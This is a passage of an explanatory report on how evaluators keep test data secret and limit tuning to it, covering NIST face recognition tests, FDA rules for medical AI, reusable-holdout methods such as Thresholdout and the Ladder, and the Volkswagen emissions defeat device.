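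PySyft's procedure offers a partial defence because the two sides decide beforehand who receives the result. If only the evaluator gets it, the developer learns nothing until publication. But companies will want to know what to fix, and they have the stronger position. Beers and Toner point out that the procedure lets the model's owner refuse any test. The owner could therefore also insist on seeing the scores, or withdraw after a bad one.

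The public log that Schnabl and colleagues propose would help against selective reporting. If evaluators ran every test in such an enclave and recorded every result, readers could count how many versions a developer had tested before announcing a score. The developer could still learn from the scores it received, so the two sides would still need a submission limit.

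## Face recognition tests at NIST: sealed software, hidden images and one submission every four months

When a developer is willing to hand over its whole system, an evaluator can keep test data secret without an enclave. For face recognition tests, developers send NIST their finished software. NIST runs it on its own computers, on photos the developers never see, and publishes the results. Each developer must then wait four months before sending another version. NIST called this programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023, when it split the programme into an evaluation of recognition and an evaluation of related tasks, such as judging image quality. Many public and private contracts expect or require a NIST result, according to *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?*, an explainer from the trade news site Biometric Update.

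### Templates, scores and thresholds

In verification, the software judges whether two photos show the same person, as at an automatic passport gate. In identification, it searches photos of many people for one face. For verification, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) specifies the functions that every submission must contain. One function turns a photo into a template, a description of the face in a format the developer chooses. Another compares two templates and returns a similarity score. NIST's program passes the photos to the software, stores the templates and collects the scores.

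A pair of images counts as a match if its score is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that score above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that score below it. Lowering the threshold reduces false non-matches but increases false matches. NIST therefore sets the threshold separately for each algorithm so that a fixed share of pairs showing different people, such as one in a million, counts as a match, and then reports the false non-match rate. This stops a developer from lowering its false non-match rate by accepting more matches.

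### What each rule prevents

NIST provides no training images, so developers collect their own. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that customers almost always use face recognition software without adapting it to their own photos, and that the test copies this. NIST tells developers which types of photo to expect and where to find public samples of some types, such as police mugshots.

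The images need to stay hidden because the people in a public test can also appear in training data. Nearly 47% of the people in LFW, a well-known public test, also appear in a popular training collection, according to research cited in *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026). Software trained on that collection has an advantage with those people, even if it trained on different photos of them. The paper finds that such overlap inflates accuracy at strict thresholds by about a factor of ten. NIST's secrecy makes overlap less likely but can't exclude it, because NIST does not see what a developer trained on.

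The software also must not adapt to the photos during the test. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) (Ongoing) Still Face 1:1 Verification* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) requires the software to give the same output for the same input, whatever it has processed before, and NIST checks for violations. Without this rule, software could adjust to NIST's photos during the test and become more accurate than it would be for a new customer.

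Submitted software may not contact a server or use any resource outside the computer's main memory, unless the specification allows it. The software could use a connection to send the photos to the developer or to run part of the task on a larger system. If NIST detects an attempt, it stops all tests for that organisation and deletes its test reports, and it may make the violation public.

Developers submit compiled code, which computers can run but people can't easily read. This lets developers keep their methods secret. They encrypt the code before sending it, and NIST promises not to pass it to anyone else without permission. Because NIST receives no source code, it has to rely on restricting and monitoring what the software does.

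NIST does give developers one set of images, for validation. The developer runs its software on them and sends NIST the outputs, and NIST checks that the software produces identical outputs on its own computers. A difference usually means something went wrong in the transfer or setup. The validation images need not resemble the test photos, and according to NIST they are no use for training or testing.

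### Four months between attempts

NIST says it makes developers wait between submissions to "limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data" and to save computing resources. Its overview page, *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), last updated in April 2025, still sets the interval at four calendar months and reserves the right to change it.

NIST made an exception to the four-month limit in autumn 2026, when it closed the identification track for a month to add new photos. Existing participants would be able to submit as soon as the track reopened on 30 November, according to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules*. This weakens the protection only slightly, since no developer had received scores on the new photos. Newcomers to the track must first show in the verification test that their algorithm misses no more than 2.5%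 of genuine pairs of visa and border photos when it is set to allow one false match in a million comparisons. About seven in ten of the algorithms with a published result would qualify, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

The wait slows tuning but does not stop it. The US company Paravision has made 23 submissions to the verification track, which would take more than seven years at one every four months. Meta had 27 variants on Chatbot Arena in one month. Luck also matters less at NIST, because the tests are far larger. If 23 versions all had a true miss rate of 0.15% and were tested on a million independent pairs of photos of the same person, the best result would on average be less than 0.01 percentage points better than the true rate. But the leading algorithms often differ by no more than that.

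Developers do not seem to need repeated scoring to get a good result. TrueSight Laboratories' first submission is tied for the lowest miss rate on visa and border photos, 0.14%, and Akor IT Services' first submission reached 0.17%. But outsiders don't know whether these companies' engineers had worked on earlier submissions elsewhere.

The limit would also fail if a developer could enter under several names, so NIST requires a signed agreement, an email address at the organisation and a "non-trivial web presence". Biometric Update could find no website for one entrant, TrueSight, in September 2026 (*New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*), so NIST may not apply the last condition strictly.

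NIST also makes selective reporting difficult. Under the *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), NIST publishes all results with the developer's name, and a developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST has received the software. A company can still advertise its best version, but buyers can look up the results of the others.

### The speech tests of the 1980s

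Speech recognition tests combined withheld test data with a shared scoring rule before NIST's face recognition tests did. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs complained that speech recognition researchers were spending a lot of money without gaining clear knowledge. When the US defence research agency DARPA started a new speech programme in the mid-1980s, it built regular tests into it. All teams could train on the same recordings. They then ran their systems on new recordings, supplied without transcripts, and sent the results to NIST. NIST scored every team by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken.

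With a shared measure, researchers could see whose methods worked, and DARPA could see whether the work it funded was making progress. Systems that learned statistical patterns from recordings overtook those built on hand-written rules, and error rates fell over the following years. NIST extended the approach to text search in 1992, and later to machine translation. But researchers tend to neglect whatever a shared measure leaves out.

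Government tests of face recognition began in the 1990s with a programme called FERET, and in 2006 NIST measured accuracy on photos that developers had never seen. In the speech tests, teams ran their own systems, so they received the test recordings but not the answers. Developers in today's face recognition tests receive neither the images nor the answers.

### Small error rates and difficult photos

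Search accuracy improved by a factor of 20 between 2014 and 2018, according to NIST figures in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). The leading verification algorithms now make very few errors on good photos. The table shows the lowest miss rates in Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, which covers NIST's October and November 2026 reports.

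| Photos compared | False matches allowed | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% |
| Visa application and border crossing | 1 in a million | 0.14% |
| Two border crossings | 1 in a million | 0.28% |
| Self-service border kiosk and border crossing | 1 in a million | 3.72% |

The last two figures may not be the best on record. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (September 2026) gave 0.16% for two border crossings and 0.53% for kiosks, both from algorithms missing from the November rankings.

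At kiosks, where travellers may not face the camera and the lighting varies, the leading developers' software fails to match about 4% of pairs of photos of the same person, roughly 25 times the rate for visa photos. A buyer who relied on the visa result to plan a kiosk would therefore greatly underestimate the errors, although both results come from the same careful test.

Results on live video are even worse. Corsight AI (2026) reported on a test of its software by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, which used video from busy city locations and watchlists of up to 180,000 images. The software found just over 89% of the people it should have found, missing about one in nine, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. In NIST's identification test, TrueSight's software missed about one in 2,000 when searching 640,000 people, with a false positive rate of 0.3%. The video figures come from a company's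 press release and the products are different, but the difference in software alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues that near-perfect NIST scores do not reflect reality and have helped to legitimise the use of face recognition around the world. Craig Watson, a manager at NIST, told Scientific American that the programme was "a core algorithm test". It does not cover a customer's cameras or staff. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* also tested software on poor-quality video, some of it filmed from more than 300 metres away. NIST's scores are good evidence of how an algorithm handles the types of image in the test, but a buyer's own images may be different.

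### Private content, public design

Truong and colleagues use NIST's programme as one of five case studies for their proposal that AI tests should have private content and a public design. They also draw on economic theory. In one model they cite, an organisation tells people it will use one of two sets of weights to reward them, but not which one, so they have to divide their effort between several goals. The researchers acknowledge that such results depend on the model's assumptions.

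The researchers use the SAT, the US college admission test, as their established example. The College Board keeps the questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The researchers rate the four AI tests as follows.

| Test | Privacy of content | Openness of design | Trust in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition | Medium to high | Moderate | High |
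| SEAL, private leaderboards from the company Scale AI | High | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| HELM, Stanford's collection of public tests | Low | High | High |
| Chatbot Arena | Medium to high | Moderate | Medium to high |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, but they help to separate two kinds of openness. HELM publishes its prompts, scoring scripts and model outputs, so anyone can check a result and any developer can train on the test. SEAL keeps its questions secret, but Scale AI, which runs SEAL, also sells AI developers training data that may resemble the test tasks. NIST has no competing product, and it publishes its methods and error rates, including error rates for different population groups.

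The proposal is unclear about whether the scoring rule should be public. Truong and colleagues classify the rule for combining answers into a score as private content, and say that Chatbot Arena's public formula encourages developers to optimise for it, but elsewhere they want scoring methods to be public. NIST's example supports publication, because developers know exactly how NIST calculates a miss rate but can't use the formula to look up an answer. The speech researchers also needed a shared rule to compare their methods. Chatbot Arena's formula is easier to exploit mainly because it counts votes, and voters reward style as well as correct answers.

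### The price of secrecy

Outsiders can't reproduce NIST's results, so they can't find its mistakes. NIST (2021) corrected its identification results to account for unsuitable images, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photos on walls behind the intended person. The correction lowered every algorithm's miss rate. Developers might have noticed such images at once, but they had no access to them.

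Hidden photos also go out of date as cameras change, and each round of scores reveals a little about them. NIST can replace them fairly easily because it holds the software. In March 2026 it added more than 2,000 never-released fingerprint images to a related evaluation and ran all active algorithms on them, according to NIST's *New ELFT Dataset* (2026). For face recognition, NIST says it runs only each developer's two latest algorithms on new data, so older results gradually become less useful for comparison.

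Everyone involved has to trust NIST, because developers must agree not to bring legal claims over the test and buyers can't repeat it. Relying on one tester also causes delays. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported that NIST suspended its face and iris tests in 2025 to upgrade its systems.

The software NIST tests may also differ from the product on sale, because NIST accepts submissions that no customer can buy. Biometric Update advises buyers to name the exact tested version in the contract. NIST does not test cloud services, so buyers of cloud-based face recognition may have no NIST score. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) offers a partial alternative, a method for estimating accuracy without labelled photos. The method's estimates for five cloud services matched those made with labels. But an outsider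 who tests a cloud service has to send it the photos.

### Sealed tests for agents

Many of NIST's rules would work for agents. An evaluator could run the refund agent on its own computers, accept one version every four months and publish every result by name. It could also reset the agent before each customer so that the agent could not learn from the test. If the shop wanted an agent that learns from its customers, the evaluator would have to allow memory within a test and erase it afterwards.

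Validation would need more adjustment. An agent may answer the same customer differently each time, so the evaluator can't require identical outputs. Instead, the evaluator could give the developer a few practice tasks and compare the agent's success rates on the developer's computers and its own. This would reveal a harness that malfunctioned on the evaluator's computers, without exposing the real tasks.

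The ban on outside connections is the main obstacle to testing AI agents this way. A sealed test, like an enclave, does not suit agents that need the live web. NIST's rules would also exclude most commercial agents, which have to contact a model on the developer's servers.

If the developer will not hand over the model or use an enclave, the evaluator can open a single connection to the model and block everything else. The tasks then reach the developer's computers, where a four-month wait between submissions does not protect them. Teams in the older speech tests also processed the test recordings on their own machines, so the organisers used new recordings for new rounds. An agent evaluator could likewise test all entrants at the same time on new tasks and then retire the tasks. SEAL similarly refuses models that may already have seen its questions.

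The drawback is the cost of writing tasks. Governments already take visa and border photos, and NIST had more than 18 million images of over 8 million people for one study of differences between population groups. But someone has to write each refund task, check that it has only one correct outcome, and fix any loopholes. An evaluator with 100 such tasks gets noisier scores than NIST and has to pay for a new set whenever the old one is no longer usable.

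## Medical AI and the reuse of test data

NIST can hide its face photos because it stores them and runs the software itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, usually does neither. A company that makes AI software for reading scans collects the test cases, runs the test and sends the FDA the results, so the FDA asks how the company kept the cases from its own engineers. The FDA also has to deal with adaptive reuse, because each new test case requires a patient, a scan and a reliable diagnosis, and companies want to reuse the cases they have.

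### Test data inside the company

The FDA's most detailed advice concerns software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, such as lung nodules or colon polyps. Such a product can reach the market if the company shows that it is as safe and effective as one already on sale. In *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, the FDA recommends testing the software on its own, using data "independent and sequestered from the data on which you developed and trained" it. Before testing, the company should decide how it will establish the correct diagnosis, score the software's marks and analyse the results. It may add difficult cases, such as scans with small polyps, but it may not choose cases based on how well the software performs on them.

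"Sequestered" is a weaker requirement here than in NIST's programmes, because the same company may own both the test data and the software, as long as the people who build the software cannot access the data.

A draft from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, would extend similar advice to AI devices in general. The FDA asks whether the test data are "sequestered from the model developers and the model development stage". It says the test data should generally come from different hospitals than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Software can learn a hospital's peculiarities instead of the disease. If the sickest patients in the training data all came from one hospital with an unusual scanner, the software might treat that scanner's images as a sign of illness, and this mistake would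 raise its score on a test with more patients from the same hospital. A similar test of the refund agent would use customers of a shop whose conversations the developer had never used.

The draft also addresses the problem seen with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where the tested model was not the released one. The company has to explain any difference between the two versions and its likely effect on safety. The FDA wants to know that nobody has adjusted the model "opportunistically in light of the test data" without the agency's agreement, and it asks companies to justify any repeated tests.

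The draft was still not final in October 2026. For fiscal 2026, the FDA had put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Until then, the radiology guidance is the firmer source, though the FDA labels even that "nonbinding recommendations".

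### A firewall between colleagues

The FDA discourages testing on the same cases twice because the software "may implicitly or explicitly become tuned to the test data". But it accepts that cases are hard to get, and will consider reuse if the company shows that the bias is small. In the radiology guidance it recommends that the company:

- draw the test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time;
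- retire cases from outdated equipment or scanning methods;
- set a small, fixed limit on how many times it uses any one case;
- keep the data from everyone outside the assessment team, especially the software's developers, and give them only summary results;
- log each access, with the person, the test conditions and the summary results.

The FDA calls the barrier between the two groups a firewall and compares it to the one in clinical trials, where a separate committee monitors the interim results so that the people who might change the trial do not see them.

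The log also makes selective reporting harder. It is meant partly to show how often the company used the same cases to test other versions of the software, including tests whose results it never sent to the FDA. A company that tested eight versions and submitted the best one would have to falsify the log to hide the other seven.

If a company reuses test cases, the FDA wants separate results for the reused cases and the new ones, much like the comparison between seen and unseen problems on FrontierMath. Suppose the software is right on 90% of 300 reused cases and 84% of 100 new ones. The 6-point gap may reflect tuning to the reused cases, but it could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. The FDA acknowledges that results from such small groups are uncertain and asks for them as a sign of the trend.

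Doctors can also become tuned to a test. The FDA often wants a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same scans with and without the software. In a companion guidance from 2022, the FDA recommends using new doctors for each study and waiting at least four weeks before a doctor rereads the same scans. If the company has changed only how the software displays its marks and has not retrained it, using new doctors may be enough to justify reusing the old scans.

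Companies apply these rules to themselves, and outsiders can rarely see how well. *How to Avoid $100k AI/ML Mistake* (2024), by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises device makers, reports that engineers at many start-ups have direct access to the test data and that nobody records when they use it. Innolitics had not seen the FDA make a start-up collect a new test set, which it says could cost $100,000 to $500,000. It sells help with such problems, so it has some reason to stress them, but its proposed fix is simple. The engineers write the scoring script, and someone else runs it, logs each run and decides which results to pass on. A team building a refund agent could set this up in an afternoon.

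The firewall works best if the company sets it up early. Lenz and Baumhardt (2025), in *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox When Developing*, point out that engineers often experiment with data before the company has decided to make a product. By the time formal controls begin, the engineers may already have worked with the future test cases.

### The locked fifth of MIDRC

An independent organisation can hold the test cases instead. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) collects scans from many imaging centres, removes information that identifies patients, and makes about 80% of them public. It keeps the rest private for testing software, as *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (2023) describes. A purely random split could leave too few patients from some groups in the private part, so MIDRC uses stratified sampling, which sorts patients into groups by characteristics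 such as demographics and divides each group in about the same proportions.

MIDRC, rather than the FDA or a device maker, controls the locked part. The University of Chicago hosts the centre. Three professional bodies for radiologists and medical physicists run it with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, according to one of them, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The FDA also has a scientific role, since two of the nine researchers that MIDRC (2023) lists for the work on the split were FDA staff.

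According to its slides, MIDRC had taken in 567,397 imaging studies by February 2025. It describes the locked part as a large test set from which it can draw samples for particular tasks. This fits the FDA's advice to draw cases at random from a growing collection. If each test uses 500 of 5,000 suitable cases, a given case appears in one test out of ten on average, and a developer who has tuned to one sample gains less from that tuning on the next.

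The locked scans are not a complete substitute for a test at new hospitals. MIDRC divides the scans it receives into public and locked sets, so both sets probably come from much the same places. Software that has learned the peculiarities of those places from the public scans could do well on the locked ones too. MIDRC also can't test every device, because it only has the kinds of scan that hospitals and professional bodies have contributed.

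### What 1,000 scores can give away

The FDA's limit on the use of each case and NIST's four-month wait between submissions are both based on the assumption that a developer can learn from scores alone, and probability theory shows how much a developer can learn this way.

Suppose a test has *n* cases with yes-or-no answers. A model's true accuracy is the share it would get right over endlessly many cases of the same kind. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, the chance that its test score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If the developer fixed *k* models before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most *k* times as large. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives

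ε = √( ln(40*k*) / 2*n* )

The error therefore grows very slowly with the number of models *k*, roughly as the square root of (ln *k*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of test cases. With 10,000 cases, the margin of error is 1.4 points for one model and only 2.3 points for 1,000 models.

The formula fails if the developer uses the scores to build the next model. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 programs that answer at random and has each one scored on the 10,000 cases. The scores scatter around 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The developer then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%, so that a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. Every program now scores at least 50% on this test, and the average is about 50.4%.

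Finally, the developer combines the 1,000 programs into one model that gives whichever answer most of them choose. Each program is right slightly more often than wrong on the test cases, and a majority vote adds up these small advantages while the random errors largely cancel. The combined model scores about 60% on the test but 50% on new cases, where every program is still guessing. The developer has inflated the test score by about ten percentage points without seeing any correct answers. Choosing the best single program, as a developer might choose a variant on Chatbot Arena, would have given a test score of only about 51.6%.

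The first formula underestimates this error because the developer did not fix the final model in advance. The final model depends on which programs the developer reversed, and *k* programs have 2^*k* possible combinations. The formula works if it covers all of them, but then ln *k* becomes ln 2^*k*, or about 0.7*k*, so the error can grow like the square root of *k*/*n*. The table shows the difference for a test with 10,000 cases.

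| Models scored | Margin of error if all were fixed in advance | False gain from reversing and voting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 29 points |

The false gain depends on the ratio of models to cases. Medical tests often have far fewer than 10,000 cases. On a test with 200 cases, 20 random programs would be enough to produce a vote that scores about 60%.

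### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy, a program called Thresholdout that stands between the developer and the held-out cases. The developer can submit as many models as the program allows, and for each one the program does the following:

1. It calculates the model's score on the training data, which the developer can see anyway, and its score on the held-out cases.
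2. It compares the two scores with a threshold, such as 4 points, to which it adds a little random noise.
3. If the scores differ by less than the threshold, it returns the training score.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with a little noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget is used up, it stops giving scores.

Suppose the random programs are tested on 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. Each program scores about 50% on both sets, so Thresholdout returns its training score. The developer can still reverse the answers of those that scored below 50% and have all the programs vote. This fits the vote to the training data, so it scores 60% there but 50% on the held-out cases. The gap exceeds the threshold, so Thresholdout reports a score of about 50%, and the developer learns that the gain was false.

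Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every score Thresholdout returns before the budget runs out is within a chosen margin of the model's true accuracy. The number of held-out cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models submitted, and roughly with the square root of the budget. A developer can therefore have a very large number of models scored if few of them overfit the training data. The proof uses methods from privacy research, in which noise hides the effect of any single case on the answers, so a developer can't gradually reconstruct the test from the scores.

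Thresholdout gives the developer less information. If two versions of a device both score within 4 points of their training scores, the developer can't tell which one does better on the held-out cases. With only 200 held-out cases, a score near 85% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so scores would often cross a 4-point threshold by chance and soon use up the budget. Many modern models also score almost perfectly on their training data, so they would cross the threshold nearly every time. A developer could compare versions on a separate practice set instead, but would then need more labelled cases.

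### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler rule, the Ladder, for public leaderboards. The leaderboard shows a developer only the best score so far, and updates it only when a new model beats it by more than a set step. The Ladder also rounds the new score to the nearest step. If the step is 1 point and the board shows 84%, a score of 84.7% leaves the board unchanged, while a score of 85.3% raises it to 85%.

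The 1,000 random programs gain almost nothing under this rule. The board will probably show 50% for the first. A later program must score above 51% to change the board, which about one in 44 will do by luck. The board then shows 51%, and the next change needs a score above 52%, which only about one program in 30,000 would reach. After 1,000 submissions the board very probably still shows 51%. The developer has learned only that one or two programs were lucky, and can't tell which of the others to reverse.

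Blum and Hardt proved a guarantee by counting the possible histories of displayed scores. The best score can rise by a full step only a limited number of times between 0% and 100%, so there are far fewer histories than the 2^*k* combinations of reversed programs. The error in the displayed best score is at most proportional to the cube root of ln(*kn*)/*n*. Extra submissions add little to this bound because *k* appears only inside the logarithm.

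The guarantee is loose for tests of ordinary size. With 10,000 cases and a step of about 5 points, the same kind of counting gives a margin of about 15 points after 1,000 submissions and 16 after 10,000. Without the Ladder, the margins would be about 19 and 59 points. Real errors should usually be much smaller, as they were with the random programs. Because the margin shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, halving it takes about eight times as many cases instead of four.

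The Ladder's main drawback for developers is that they don't learn how a worse model did, or whether a small improvement was real. The method suits a public ranking, but a team trying to fix a device needs to know more. The Ladder's guarantee also covers only the best score, whereas Thresholdout's covers every score it returns.

### Reuse in theory and in practice

The random programs are a worst case, because real developers are trying to improve their models and change them for reasons other than the last score. Evidence from large public tests, such as the Kaggle contests that Roelofs and colleagues studied, suggests that ordinary reuse does much less harm. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered new test images for ImageNet, a collection that researchers had reused for years. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images, but their ranking mostly held. The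 researchers attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder, not to reuse.

One reason may be that competing models are alike. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers agree on far more answers than their accuracy alone would suggest. The classifiers' scores therefore tend to be too high or too low together, and developers learn less about the test from scoring 100 similar models than from scoring 100 unrelated ones.

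The FDA has less reason to be reassured, because tests of medical AI are smaller and the agency now allows planned updates. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a company describe future changes to its AI software in advance and then make them without a new application for each. Every update needs testing, and the company will want to use the cases it already has.

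FDA researchers studied the effect of reusing test data, as described in *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*. They changed and retrained five kinds of machine learning algorithm over several rounds and tested each version on the same fairly small dataset. They measured the chance that an algorithm rates a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. Over the rounds, the measured chance rose well above the true one. Thresholdout reduced this bias but made the results more uncertain.

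These results are compatible with the evidence from Kaggle and ImageNet, because each round of tuning matters more when the test is small. They also explain why the FDA recommends fairly simple controls. New cases, a growing collection and a low limit on reuse all reduce the number of attempts per case, and none of them requires a company with a few hundred cases to add noise to its results.

### Accurate scores and patients' health

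A company can follow all these rules and still not measure how well its software works in medical practice. Testing detection software on its own shows how often it marks the right place on a scan. A reader study comes closer to medical practice because it shows whether doctors do better with the software than without it. But the doctors know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers, and the FDA warns that they may read scans differently as a result.

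Better readings of scans do not necessarily improve patients' health. Software might help doctors find more small lung nodules, but if most of the extra nodules are harmless, patients gain little and go through unnecessary follow-up scans and biopsies. To find out whether the software improves health, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors used it with similar patients whose doctors did not.

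The FDA is considering how to handle this gap for generative AI devices, which accept open-ended questions and can answer the same one differently each time. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency has suggested a two-stage assessment modelled on the training of doctors. A device would first take benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge, safety and communication. The company would then have to show that it works under real or realistic conditions, with evidence ranging from old patient records to a new clinical study. The paper is for discussion only and does not propose a policy, according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

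A 2026 study of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA found only three that anyone had tested to see whether they improve patients' health. The others may well help patients, and a trial that could prove it may take years and thousands of participants. But a hospital choosing among the others can at best compare how accurately they read scans or how much they help doctors do so.

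## Car approval: Volkswagen's emissions software and crash protection on one side

Carmakers, like makers of medical devices, have to show that a new product meets official requirements before they sell it. The procedures are public, so a carmaker knows the speeds, barriers and limits years in advance and designs its cars to pass. Often this is the point of the test, since a car designed to do well in a crash test will usually protect its driver better in a real crash. But a car can also be designed to do well only in the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test, and some other companies strengthened only the side of the car that hit the barrier in a crash test.

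### One certificate for thousands of cars

In the European Union, a national authority approves each new type of car. A testing body chosen by the authority, called a technical service, tests an early example, and the authority's certificate then covers every car the company builds to that design. Before the EU reformed this system in 2018, testing focused mainly on prototypes, according to the German carmakers' association VDA.

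In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards. The government does not approve crash safety in advance, but it tests some of the cars later. For emissions, carmakers need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model year, but they run the tests and report the results themselves. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues a separate approval for cars sold in that state.

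In the laboratory, the car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a drive cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds, while instruments measure the exhaust. Using the same cycle in every laboratory makes the results of different cars comparable, but a fixed sequence is also easy for software to recognise.

US rules already covered this. A carmaker has to describe every feature that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. A feature that makes the controls less effective in normal driving, without an accepted reason such as protecting the engine, counts as a "defeat device", and EPA does not certify cars that have one. But EPA relied on carmakers to report these features.

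### Volkswagen's two modes

Volkswagen admitted the following facts in a 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. In 2006 its engineers were developing a diesel engine for the US, where a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, would apply from 2007. Their supervisors realised that the team could not design an engine that met the limit and also attracted enough buyers. The engineers then wrote software, based on an idea from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, that recognised the standard drive cycles used in emissions tests. The cars met the NOx limit during tests, but on the road the software made the emission controls much less effective, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

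Some engineers objected. At a meeting in November 2006, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

Audi built a defeat device into its larger 3.0-litre engine too. That engine used a urea solution called AdBlue to reduce NOx, and the software injected less of it in normal driving. This allowed a smaller AdBlue tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services. According to an EPA release reproduced by ScienceBlog, the cars changed their settings exactly one second after the initial phases of the standard test ended.

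The software in the smaller engine sometimes ran in test mode on the road. In 2012 parts were failing in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode too long, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that the car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test. They also made it check the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't turn the wheel on a dynamometer. Volkswagen put this feature into new cars and added it to older ones during maintenance. It told customers and regulators that the update improved the cars.

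### Three diesel cars on ordinary roads

European researchers had already found that diesel cars driven on the road emitted on average four to seven times the NOx limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted comparable measurements for the US and hired a team at West Virginia University. The team received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

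Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* and drove them on five routes in California covering motorways, cities and hills. They also drove one of them, car B, for nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. CARB's laboratory tested two of the cars on the standard cycle, where the limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

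| Car | NOx on the standard laboratory cycle | NOx on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested by CARB | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the hills |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. The researchers checked all three cars for fault codes, found none, and compared their portable equipment with the laboratory's instruments. Engine temperature is unlikely to explain the gap, because cold engines usually emit more NOx, and the laboratory cycle includes a cold start while the engines were already warm on the road. Car C showed that a diesel could meet the limit in most kinds of driving.

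Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They identified the cars only by letter, though A and B were Volkswagen Group models, and limited their conclusions to the three vehicles they tested. These gaps were too large to be due to chance, although three cars would normally be too few to judge a product.

### Questions, answers and a second round of tests

Volkswagen staff learned of the results in March 2014. Over the next year and a half, CARB and EPA asked increasingly specific questions, and CARB ran further tests. Volkswagen's staff gave false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs that did not address the cause. The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed supervisors' instructions and told CARB that some of the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer.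 Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September.

On 18 September, EPA issued a notice of violation covering four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The case eventually involved about 585,000 cars in the US. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their NOx emissions at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes and had to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

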